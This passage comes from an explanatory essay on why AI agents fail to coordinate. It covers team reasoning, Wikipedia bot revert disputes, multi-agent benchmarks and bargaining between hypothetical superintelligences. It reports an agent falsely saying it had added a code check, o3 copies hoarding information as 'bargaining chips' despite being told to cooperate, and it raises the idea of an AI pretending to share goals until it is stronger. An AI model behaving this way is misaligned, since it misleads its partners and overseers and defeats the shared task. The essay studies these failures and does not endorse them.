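The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed another solution, called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what you will do?" He finds the best combination of actions and does his part in it. Pushing seems obvious because most of us reason this way when we look at the table and see that "we" could get 10.

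But team reasoning can go wrong if only one of the two is doing it. Suppose each is a team reasoner with probability w, and anyone who is not holds back. If team reasoners always push, the average score is

10w² + 6(1 − w)²

This is better than 6, their score if nobody pushes, only when w is above 75%. Bacharach allowed for such doubts by having team reasoners choose the plan that is best given the chance that some members are not taking part. They then have to agree on that chance. If Whiff puts it at 80% and Poof at 70%, Whiff pushes, Poof does not, and they score 0.

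Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, argues that utilitarians should treat both team reasons and individual reasons as fundamental. The two can conflict. When Poof is asleep, Whiff's part in the best team plan is to push, but he will do more good by not pushing. A theory that recognises both kinds of reason therefore needs a way to reconcile them.

Team reasoning also gives no answer when several plans are equally good, as with the buttons that only one person should push. Schelling noticed that people often coordinate in such cases by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. Two people who each pick a number from 1 to 100 at random will match once in a hundred tries on average, but when people try to match without conferring, many choose 1, 50 or 100. For Whiff and Poof, the 10 stands out because it is the highest score.

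However, Whiff should choose the option that stands out only if he expects Poof to choose it, and the same is true of Poof. Focal points work when people already expect each other to use them and the same things stand out to all of them.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested whether AI systems meet these conditions. They gave more than 20 language models multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in earlier experiments. When the goal was to match an unseen partner, the models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models had particular trouble when the answer that stood out to people depended on culture. On the Nottingham questions, they tended to choose central options instead.

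More reasoning did not clearly help, and sometimes it hurt. One model often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. Models from the same family matched each other more often because their answers varied less. The models did as well as people or better once the researchers asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans. The main comparison used models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better without that hint. Still, the result fits Regan's diagnosis that a player can reason flawlessly and not know what will seem obvious to the other player.

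### Two rules for letting an ambulance through

A convention can take the place of a focal point, but agents that each follow a sensible convention can do worse than agents that have learned none. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules for letting an ambulance through, where drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, where they pull over to the left. The two models then drove on a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind them. A separate model described each scene in words, and the two driving models chose their moves without first agreeing on a rule.

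The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, while copies without the special training blocked it in 2 of 40. Two drivers who picked sides at random, and failed whenever they picked opposite ones, would block it in about 20 of 40. The trained pair did worse than chance because each had learned a rule that reliably clashed with the other's.

GPT-3.5 was already old when the study came out in 2025 and is far behind current models. The test was also simple, with no steering or real sensors. A current model would know both countries' rules and could probably tell from the road signs which applied. That knowledge would help less where no signs show which rule the other agent is following.

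Each of these runs ended with one bad outcome, but when agents can act again, they can keep undoing each other's changes. Suppose Whiff has pushed his button, Poof has not, and both can change their minds every minute. Whiff sees that Poof is holding back, so he releases his button. At the same moment, Poof sees that Whiff is pushing, so he pushes too. They have swapped places and still score 0. If each keeps responding to the other's last move, they will swap places forever, although both are trying to help.

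Programs that edit the same text can get into a similar loop without responding to each other. If one program shortens a certain kind of link and another lengthens it, each undoes the other's changes every time it runs.

### How often Wikipedia's bots revert each other

Wikipedia has had many such programs, called bots, which volunteers write to handle routine editing such as checking spelling, undoing vandalism and adding links. The bots have no aims beyond their code, but their developers usually share the aim of improving the encyclopedia.

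In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010, roughly their first ten years. They counted reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's work by restoring an earlier version of an article. On the English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human editor reverted other people about 3 times. The table shows the English figures alongside those for three other editions.

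| Edition | Reverts of other bots, per bot | Reverts of other people, per person | Reverts of other bots as a share of bots' edits | Reverts of other people as a share of people's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 105 | 3.1 | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Portuguese | 185 | 2.3 | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| Arabic | 162 | 2.2 | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| German | 24 | 2.2 | 0.4% | 6.9% |

The last two columns give a very different impression from the first two. Bots made so many edits that reverts of other bots were a tiny fraction of the total, and Tsvetkova and colleagues accepted that the higher counts did not mean bots fought more than people. They were more struck by the pattern over time, with bots typically reverting each other about a month apart and some pairs continuing for years. Among pairs of English bots with any reverts between them, 46% had reverted each other, compared with 9% of human pairs.

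Most of these reverts involved bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Niels Bohr to the French one. The same few bots did much of the reverting in every language, often on the same articles. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that the editions had slightly different naming rules, and that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. If so, the bots were in the same position as the American and Indian drivers.

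### Upkeep that looks like fighting

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis and reached a very different conclusion. They collected 924,945 reverts of one bot by another in seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and investigated what the bots had been doing.

One supposed fight was between Xqbot and DarknessBot, over a page that redirected readers to the current title of an article about relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009, a human editor added spaces around the dash in that title, and Xqbot updated the redirect to match. Seven months later, another editor took the spaces out, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the text that Xqbot had replaced, so it counted as a revert. Both bots were running the same code for this task, so any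 disagreement was between the people who had renamed the article.

The largest apparent attack came in March 2013, after the period Tsvetkova and colleagues studied. In 20 days, a program called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia. It was removing links between languages because a shared database called Wikidata now supplied them. A committee that approves Wikipedia's bots had already discussed and agreed to the task.

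Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts using the short summaries that bots leave with their edits, and checked samples by hand. Updating redirects and maintaining links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. In 93.9% of cases, the bot whose edit had been undone never reverted back on the same page. This helps explain the high share of pairs in which each bot had reverted the other. Two maintenance bots that work on thousands of pages will each undo some of the other's edits, even if they rarely revert each other back and forth on the same page.

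They estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts in articles were real conflict, with an upper limit of 4%. For the lower figure, they looked for pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page, with each revert coming within 180 days, and excluded the kinds of work they had identified as routine.

### The fights that were real

Mathbot and FrescoBot came closest to a pure clash of conventions. A Wikipedia link can contain just its target, or the target followed by the text to display. When the two are identical, the display text is unnecessary, and FrescoBot removed it. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, always included both. FrescoBot shortened the links every month or two, and Mathbot lengthened them again at its next daily update. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012 and produced 41 reverts. The developers didn't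 disagree about what the lists should contain, and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem when someone raised it.

RussBot and Cydebot fought because they had different information. In August 2009, editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to use the console's full name. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles to the new category, but forgot to update the page that RussBot relied on, which still listed the short name as correct. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer, who was watching it closely, noticed and corrected the page. Like the F-15 pilots and the controllers, the two bots would have worked together if they had had the same information.

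Another fight came from a programming error. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but in July 2016 a bug made it delete parts of those references. AnomieBOT repaired them, and CyberBot II damaged them again. Both developers wanted the references to stay, but their bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic.

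One of Mathbot's disputes did reflect different aims. Its lists linked to redirects and to pages that distinguish topics with similar names. Mathematics editors found this useful for organising their work, but Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged it, and other bots kept changing the links. After two months and 17,500 words of discussion, the humans agreed that the public lists would follow the guidelines and the mathematicians would keep separate lists for their own use.

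Geiger and Halfaker are right that counting reverts doesn't show how often bots fought, and their case studies undermine the idea that the bots were at war. Their 0.5% figure is less certain, because they left out fights in which the bots took more than 180 days to respond. They also treated all link maintenance as routine, even though that is where Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected a clash of naming rules. Both researchers were long-standing Wikipedians, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site. That helped them interpret the records, but it may have made them more sympathetic to the bots.

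Even so, the figure cannot be far too low. Across the seven editions, bots made 30,642 article reverts that came within 180 days and were part of a repeated exchange. If all of them had been fights, including the link maintenance, they would still be only about 5.5% of the reverts between bots in articles.

The original claim is still right that helpful bots sometimes undo each other's work, and can do so for years. Neither Mathbot nor FrescoBot could detect that its edits never lasted, so the loop continued until a person noticed it. Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. This is reassuring about the site's human editors, but it is little evidence of how bots would manage without them.

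### After the links moved to Wikidata

Reverts between bots in English articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, the year of Addbot's clean-up, and fell to 13,245 in 2016. On the Chinese Wikipedia, they fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed the conflict they had described was over, because each article's links to other languages now came from one shared record, so bots no longer had to keep separate lists consistent across hundreds of editions.

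Nobody seems to have repeated Geiger and Halfaker's classification with newer data. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still attributes reverts between bots mainly to conflicting guidelines, which does not fit the finding that most of these reverts were routine maintenance. Bots still make about 15% of all contributions to Wikipedia, according to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026).

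Bots do even more on Wikidata. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) reports that about 100 bots are active there each month and that bots make 52% of all edits. Edit wars still happen in this shared database. *Leveraging Wikidata's edit history in knowledge graph refinement tasks* (2022) looked for values that were added, removed or replaced, and then restored. The entry for a person's sex or gender had the most edit wars, although the count includes vandalism and does not show how many involved bots.

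## Teams of AI agents given the same goal

Mathbot and FrescoBot undid each other's edits for two and a half years, and neither could ask the other what it was trying to do, as language models can. Copies of one model should also have almost identical priors, and a developer can give them all the same goal in the same words. If the copies still get in each other's way, different priors are probably not the cause.

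Identical instructions do not guarantee identical motives, though. In Tyler's formula, an instruction is something an agent perceives, while its motive is what its training led it to want. A model that follows instructions well will adopt the goal it is given. But training may also have taught it to care about its own score. Copies that all care about their own scores have symmetric motives, each wanting a good score for itself, even if their instructions tell them to cooperate. Researchers who choose the instructions still have to infer the motives from what the agents do.

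### Two copies with half a map each

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. They gave each of two copies of a model a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies could write to each other however they liked, but they could take a step only when both agreed on it, and stepping into a wall ended the game.

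Most of the models could at least partly solve these mazes alone, and half were nearly perfect with a complete map. Only about a third did clearly worse when a single agent had to combine the two half-maps, but almost every model did worse when two copies had to combine them by talking. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer to it, pairs of GPT-4.1 averaged 0.55, pairs of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39, and pairs of o3, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, averaged 0.88. GPT-5 did almost as well in pairs as alone.

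In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 both started in the top left corner, which they called (1,1). Only the first copy could see that the cell to the right was clear, and only the second could see that the cell below was a wall.

1. The first copy gave the row before the column, without saying so. It called the cell to the right (1,2), reported that it was clear and suggested moving there. It also listed (2,1), the cell below, as clear, although its map did not show what was there.
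2. The second copy listed its walls with the column first, so the wall below became (1,2). It then objected that the first copy's suggestion, (1,2), was a wall. It proposed moving down to (2,1) instead, trusting the first copy's report that this cell was clear.
3. The first copy decided that the cell to the right must be a wall after all, even though its own map showed a path there. It apologised and agreed to move down.

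The agents had mistakenly agreed to walk into the wall. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same whichever coordinate comes first, so they did not reveal the mistake.

This resembles the clash between the drivers who had learned American and Indian road rules, except that the two copies of Grok 3 had the same training. Grok 3 can write coordinates either way and has to pick one each time. Its copies can pick differently because models generate text partly at random, and because the second copy was replying to a message while the first had none to reply to. Two agents can therefore share a prior about which convention people use and still use different ones.

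The two copies probably had motives about as close to identical as instructions can make them. They would reach the goal together or not at all, and neither had its own score. The prompt mentioned a leaderboard for speed, which may have made them rush, but it gave neither copy a reason to beat the other.

The copies might have done better if they had argued more. Davidson and colleagues found that the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower between copies than in mixed pairs. In one mixed pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and said that a clear cell was a wall. Grok 3 mini pointed out that Gemini had earlier described the cell as clear, and Gemini corrected itself. The first Grok 3 copy, by contrast, was correct about the cell to its right but gave way at once.

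Two weaker models also got substantially better results when o3 wrote only the opening message and a copy of the weaker model then took over. In that message, o3 spelled out how to number the rows and columns.

### One agent with both halves

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended this method to 32 kinds of puzzle, from mazes to family trees and meeting schedules, and ran them on 11 models. They measured

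collaboration tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of two copies with half each

Team theory implies that one ideal agent with all the information does at least as well as a team of ideal agents, because it could always do whatever the team would have done. The table gives average scores out of 1 for the three families of puzzle.

| | Paths and maps | Networks and family trees | Schedules and logic puzzles |
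|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with the whole puzzle | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One agent with both halves, not yet combined | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Two copies with half each | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The pairs lost 28% of the solo score overall. A single agent that had to combine the halves itself lost very little, so the models could understand the puzzles and combine the halves. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two copies had to combine them through conversation.

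Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four faults. Agents stated facts that neither half of the puzzle contained, failed to ask for facts they lacked, never wrote out the combined picture, or accepted an answer without checking it. About two thirds of the failed conversations had at least two of these faults. In one failed conversation, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the walls on a street map with the rows and columns swapped, much as Grok 3 had. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls. In another, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step through a maze and then said they had finished.

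The researchers then added four rules to the prompt, one for each omission. For example, an agent had to say where each fact came from, and its partner had to rework the answer before either could end the conversation. The rules recovered about 38% of the loss, give or take 14 percentage points. They helped most with schedules and logic puzzles (about half recovered) and least with paths and maps (about a quarter). The agents finished in slightly fewer turns but wrote more in each.

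As in the mazes, neither copy could gain at the other's expense. The copies wanted the same answer but assembled it poorly, and nothing in these failures looks like an attack.

### Promises about code

Programmers who work together have to coordinate their actions as well as combine their information. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source projects. Each task calls for two new, compatible features that usually require changes to the same code. Two agents running the same model each worked on one feature in a separate copy of the project, and they could message each other at any time. Software then merged their changes, and the pair succeeded only if both features passed their tests.

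Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Some of that decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If two features both pass 68.6% of the time, and each passes independently, each passes about 83% of the time. At that rate, three would all pass 57% of the time, and four would 47% of the time. The actual results were lower, which suggests that the agents also interfered with each other more as the team grew, though 46 tasks is a small sample.

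Pairs of agents succeeded about as often when they could not communicate as when they could. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashing edits but didn't prevent other failures. One pair agreed exactly which lines each would edit and still failed, because they never discussed what values their code should use.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts by hand to find the causes. In 42%, an agent acted as if its partner were not doing what it had clearly said it was doing. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. The other 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as an unanswered question. In one case of a broken promise, an agent said it would add a check at particular lines of the code and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner had relied on the promise and could not see the first agent's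 copy of the project.

Unlike a rising power that goes back on a deal, the agent that left out the check gained nothing by breaking its promise, and it helped cause the whole task to fail. Harsher penalties would do little for an agent that already has every reason to keep its promises, but its partner needs a way to verify that it has kept them. In *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, a Stanford article about the study, Myers suggests regularly testing how well the pieces fit together and letting agents share their screens.

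Each agent in this study had its own feature to deliver and could not read the description of the other agent's feature, so even their instructions differed. This makes the pair closer to agents serving different users. An agent that cared only about its own feature would often have behaved the same way as one that cared about both. But unlike two rulers who both want Milan, both agents could have had everything they wanted, because the researchers had already written a version of each project that contained all the features.

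Some agents overwrote their partners' work, which looks like the reverts on Wikipedia. Typically, though, they expected the two sets of changes to merge cleanly. The more successful pairs agreed in advance on who would edit what, for example by giving each agent its own range of lines and having both confirm the split. Edits clashed in 29% of attempts when an agent's first message contained a plan, and in 51% when it did not.

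### Ten agents that could share for free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) is the study that comes closest to a fight and the one with the most explicit common goal. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds in an imaginary company. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information out of 100, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could send a piece without penalty and kept a copy. The researchers told every agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate with the others.

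The best policy is simply for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for and hand in each task as soon as it can. A program that did this completed about 204 tasks. Ten copies of o3 completed 34, or 17% as many.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. If software makes all the requests and a team still does badly, its agents are probably failing to send what others ask for. If software answers all the requests and a team still does badly, its agents must be failing to ask or to hand in their work. The table gives results for six of the eight models, as a share of the 204 tasks.

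| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software sends the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1 mini performed poorly however much help it had. o3 performed almost perfectly when software shared the information, but very badly when copies of o3 had to share it themselves. The researchers also searched the agents' private notes for language about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found it in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent noted that a piece of information would make "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before it sent anything, and if ten copies all did that, none would get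 the information it needed.

The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which the researchers also classed as uncooperative. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software took over the requests, although this should have made its job easier. When its agents made their own requests, they answered 95% of them, and their notes almost never mentioned withholding. With automatic requests, they failed to submit about 40% of the tasks for which they had every piece, a problem unrelated to sharing. The software asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have had more messages than it could handle.

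o3's bargaining could mean that each copy wanted revenue for itself. The prompt included a table of how much each agent had earned, with the reader's own line marked "YOU". An agent that cares only about its own line neither gains nor loses when it gives information away, but it may hope to get something in return by holding out. Copies that all reason like this have symmetric motives, even though every one of them has read an instruction to maximise the total.

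A test with payments supports this reading. When the sender earned $1,000 for each piece it shared, o3's teams almost tripled their output, to 100 tasks. An agent maximizing total revenue already had a stronger reason to share, because each completed task earned $10,000 and needed only four pieces. If o3 had already been giving weight to the other agents' revenue, the extra $1,000 should not have made so much difference.

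But the agents may have withheld some pieces because they mistakenly believed they would lose whatever they sent. The o3 agent that planned to wait for replies said it wanted to "retain what I need". The agents' instructions referred to transferring information, and the list of rules left out the fact that the sender kept a copy. An agent could have noticed that a piece it had sent was still in its inventory, but it might never have looked. Spelling out the best policy raised o3's output by 83% without changing anyone's rewards, which would be surprising if selfishness were the only cause of the withholding.

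The researchers also hid the table of earnings, along with public notices and the agents' earlier notes. o3 then completed 22% more tasks and GPT-4.1 mini more than doubled its small total, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer. Because the researchers hid all this information at once, the result does not show whether seeing each other's earnings had made the agents competitive.

Whatever its cause, the withholding meets the definition of a fight, though a mild one. The o3 agents blocked one another, every agent earned less as a result, and they could easily have reached an outcome that was better for all of them.

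### Whether more capable agents do better

These studies seem to disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Sun and colleagues found that the loss from working in pairs shrank steadily as models became more capable. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score, while GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 as a pair. On schedules and logic puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than one agent with the whole puzzle. But Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its team's output.

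Both results are less certain than they sound. Sun and colleagues report that the trend had no exceptions, but their chart appears to rank the models by the size of the loss, which would guarantee a perfect ordering. The large gap between the weakest models and GPT-5 is still hard to dismiss. Yadav and colleagues used only eight models and measured ability by how people rated the models' answers in a chat contest. They found a correlation of 0.16, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

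The two findings can also both be right, because the tasks tested different things. In the puzzles, a pair produced one answer and had nothing to bargain over. In the imaginary company, each agent had its own tasks and its own line in the table of earnings. Copies of o3 were among the best partners in the mazes and among the worst colleagues in the company. o3 explained a coordinate system clearly, so it could surely have worked out how to answer a request for sales figures. Greater ability seems to help agents coordinate when they want the same thing, but it does not ensure that they do.

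This agrees with Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will become rarer as models improve, while conflict may not. Training may also matter more than ability, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 shared freely without any bonus, but GPT-5 mini, a newer model than either, often did not.

Some kinds of coordination may be difficult even for copies with nothing to bargain over. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested models in games against copies of themselves. The copies knew they were playing each other but could not communicate. In most two-player games, several models scored above the game's equilibrium, especially when both copies had to choose the same action. Models with downloadable weights did worse when the copies had to choose different actions, as in Regan's game with two buttons that only one person should push. In team games with three possible actions, most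 models scored below the equilibrium, and larger models were not reliably better.

Even if agents coordinate better, a team may still not be worth using. *PACE* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues of 260 set-ups, in which adding agents that communicated made results worse once a single agent could get about 45% of a task right. Teammates can add less to a strong agent's work but still take up its time. However, *PACE* notes that the high and low solo scores came from different tests, so the 45% threshold may reflect the tasks more than the agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, also cites an analysis of seven popular multi-agent systems that often found very little gain over a single agent.

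The newest models in the four main studies were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and current models are much more capable. Pairs of GPT-5 agents had almost no trouble with the mazes, so the mazes would probably be too easy to reveal much about most current models. The programming tasks and the imaginary company would be more informative. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, teams of agents running the more recent Opus 5 still did worse than a single coordinator, but those agents served different users.

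### Ten thousand agents on one proof

Much larger teams have succeeded at much harder work. In September 2026, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. Mathematicians had been trying to settle this question for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof as a written argument and in a form a computer can check.

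About 100 agents first spent some 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations. Roughly 10,000 then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The system organised its agents into groups that could communicate internally, The Brighter Side's *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reports. So thousands of copies of a model can pursue one goal without stopping each other's work.

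The agents on the Navier–Stokes work do not seem to have talked much. International Business Times reports that they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. That is about 270 messages per agent, or three an hour, and one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, the agents did most of their work alone. The pairs in *CooperBench*, by comparison, spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages.

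A large team is also better suited to finding a proof than to building software. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding the key idea, there is a more than 99.99% chance that at least one of them will, and the others' failures do no harm. But if 100 agents each write one part of a program that needs every part, and each part has a 99% chance of working, the program has only a 37% chance of working. An agent can also check a step in a proof by reading it, whereas the programmers had to rely on what their partners told them about code they could not see.

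A long proof takes more than search, because its steps have to use the same definitions and fit together. The agents must therefore have avoided or caught mistakes like the Grok 3 pair's swapped coordinates. But the totals don't show how much work the agents duplicated or how often they ignored each other, and a team of 10,000 could succeed despite a lot of both.

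## Superintelligences whose values have converged

One company built all 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes proof and gave them their goal. In a more hypothetical case, rival developers separately build several superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human at almost everything) that still come to want the same things. Pearce expected such minds to agree because each would feel the others' pain, but they might also converge for other reasons. The claim that converged values bring peace looks strongest in this case.

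### The argument for peace

Take two such systems, A and B. Both give every outcome the same score, whoever gains by it, both start from the same prior, and both of these facts are common knowledge. If A lied to B, B would act on a false picture of the world, and the result would be worse by A's own scoring. So A tells the truth, and B knows it. They exchange evidence until they agree on the odds, and then any joint plan has the same expected utility for both. Call the best plan (a\*, b\*). For any other action a that A could take,

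E[u(a\*, b\*)] ≥ E[u(a, b\*)]

Neither superintelligence can gain by departing from the plan, so they don't need a treaty to enforce it. A fight would destroy something both value, and they could have reached the same division of resources without fighting.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Each believes what the other reports | Identical motives, and common knowledge of them |
| After talking, they agree on the odds | A common prior that both know they share, and a way to pass on all their evidence |
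| Neither minds which of them holds power | Identical motives about outcomes, with no preference about who brings them about |
| Both follow one leader's plan | All of the above, and time to talk before acting |

If its premises are true, the argument holds, except possibly over long distances. It rules out bluffing and broken promises, two of the main causes of war on Clifton's list. If several plans are equally good, the leader can pick one and announce it. But a reply from the nearest star would take more than eight years, and systems that had to act sooner would be guessing at each other's choices, like Whiff and Poof.

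### What exactly has converged

Two systems could have identically worded values and still be rivals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that people care far more about their own hunger than about hunger in general. It also gives the example of someone in a very rich future who wants more galactic-scale art installations than a rival has. If two superintelligences converged on that wish, no division of the galaxies could satisfy both. Each would have reason to lie and would care a great deal about who held power.

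Superintelligences might also converge on avoiding a catastrophe while disagreeing about much else. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and both would probably have preferred complete surrender, yet they came close to nuclear war. The article argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might have done no better, because intelligence doesn't settle which of several acceptable deals to hold out for.

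Two AIs that are both committed to fairness can still fail to reach a deal. Suppose their developers agree that the AIs should accept any fair deal and refuse any unfair one. One available deal gives the first developer 5 and the second 2, and another gives each of them 3. If one AI learned in training that fairness means the highest total, and the other learned that it means equal shares, each will refuse the other's offer and both developers will get nothing.

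People from different societies differ in a similar way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk article cites a study in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, while Western students usually offered 42% to 48%. Most studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one. The article treats this lower cooperation as weak evidence, since people may simply distrust strangers.

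Any method the two AIs used to choose between their ideas of fairness would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the method too. The article concludes that there are "incompatibility problems all the way down". Game theory gives little help because many games have several equilibria. Daniel Filan listed this among his reasons for thinking game theory overrated when he interviewed the researcher Caspar Oesterheld on the podcast AXRP (2023).

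Each of these AIs still served its own developer, so their motives were not strictly identical. If both had cared only about the total, they would have taken the first deal at once. Developers who agree on how to measure the common good may therefore still build AIs that clash, unless they also agree on what each AI should do when the other falls short of that standard.

### Different priors

Separately built systems may start from different priors. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI's prior about other agents could depend on the random numbers that set its initial weights, or on which opponents it happened to train against. More evidence may not remove the difference, because other agents' behaviour often fits several explanations.

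Suppose A threatens to do 50 units of damage unless B hands over something worth 20 units. B should give in if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that A has really bound itself to act. A, judging by its own prior, assumes that B will put the chance at 60%, so it binds itself and makes the threat. But B puts the chance at 30%, expects to lose only 15 units on average by refusing, and refuses. A then carries out a threat that neither wanted carried out. This could not have happened if they had known that they shared a prior. If that prior had put the chance at 60%, B would have given in, and if it had put the chance at 30%, A would have foreseen the refusal and made no threat.

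Agents with identical motives would have no reason to threaten each other, since A would be threatening to lower its own score. Some danger would remain if their priors differed. Forethought points out that two people who both became classical utilitarians, and wanted only as much happiness as possible, would still need to agree on which kinds of brain or machine produce happiness most efficiently.

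Two AIs with that aim could disagree about whether very small digital minds can be happy. Suppose one thinks it 80% likely and the other 10%. The energy of one star could run small minds worth 10 if they can be happy and nothing if they can't, or large minds worth 4 in either case. The first AI values the small minds at 8 and the second at 1, so each believes the other would waste at least half the value it could get from every star it controlled.

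The AIs are in the same position as the two partners who disagreed about the rocket, except that the partners could have learned from further launches. The AIs may never resolve their disagreement if nobody finds a way to tell a happy mind from one that only behaves as if it were happy.

### Proving that a goal is shared

The argument for peace also assumes that each system knows what the other wants, but watching the other's behavior may not be enough to tell. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* explains why with the ultimatum game. Suppose a player always rejects offers of less than 40 out of 100. It may hate being treated unfairly, or it may not mind and refuse low offers only to get better ones in future.

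Both explanations predict the same choices in every game anyone has watched. Where M₁ and M₂ are the two explanations, Bayes' rule therefore gives

P(M₁ | choices) / P(M₂ | choices) = P(M₁) / P(M₂)

Someone who began 80% sure that the player was protecting its reputation will still be 80% sure after a million games. Suppose that person then has to make the player a private offer, with no future games. A player concerned only with reputation would accept 1, so offering 1 yields 79.2 on average, while offering 40 yields 60. The person therefore offers 1, and if the player actually hates unfairness, it rejects the offer and both get nothing.

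Goals raise the same difficulty. An AI that shares your aims and an AI that plans to pretend until it is stronger may act identically for years. Agents can also deliberately act in ways that hide what they want. Two superintelligences with identical motives could each suspect the other of pretending, as the two loyal guards did, and a strong enough suspicion would give them reason to fight.

### Promises made too early

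Agents can also clash because of commitments they made before they met. Suppose two AIs will have to divide 100 units. Each can bind itself in advance to accept no less than 60, or it can stay flexible. If only one has bound itself, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. Two flexible AIs get 50 each, and if both have bound themselves, they fight and get nothing. If an AI assigns probability q to the other having bound itself, binding itself yields an expected 60(1 − q) and staying flexible yields an expected 50 − 10q. Binding is better whenever q is below 20%, so if each puts q at 10%, both bind themselves and they fight.

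Researchers call the wider danger a commitment race. An AI that commits first can leave the other to respond to its decision, so each has reason to commit early, before it knows much about the other. Clifton notes that better ways of making commitments credible do not solve this, because the agents choose their commitments while still unsure of each other's.

Agents with identical motives have nothing to gain by refusing to yield resources to each other, but before contact neither knows that the other shares its motives. A benevolent AI might bind itself never to yield resources to a stranger, to protect itself from hostile ones. It could make an exception for strangers who share its values, but then every hostile AI would claim to share them. Two benevolent AIs that had both made this commitment could end up in a standoff that neither would have chosen.

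### Merger or war

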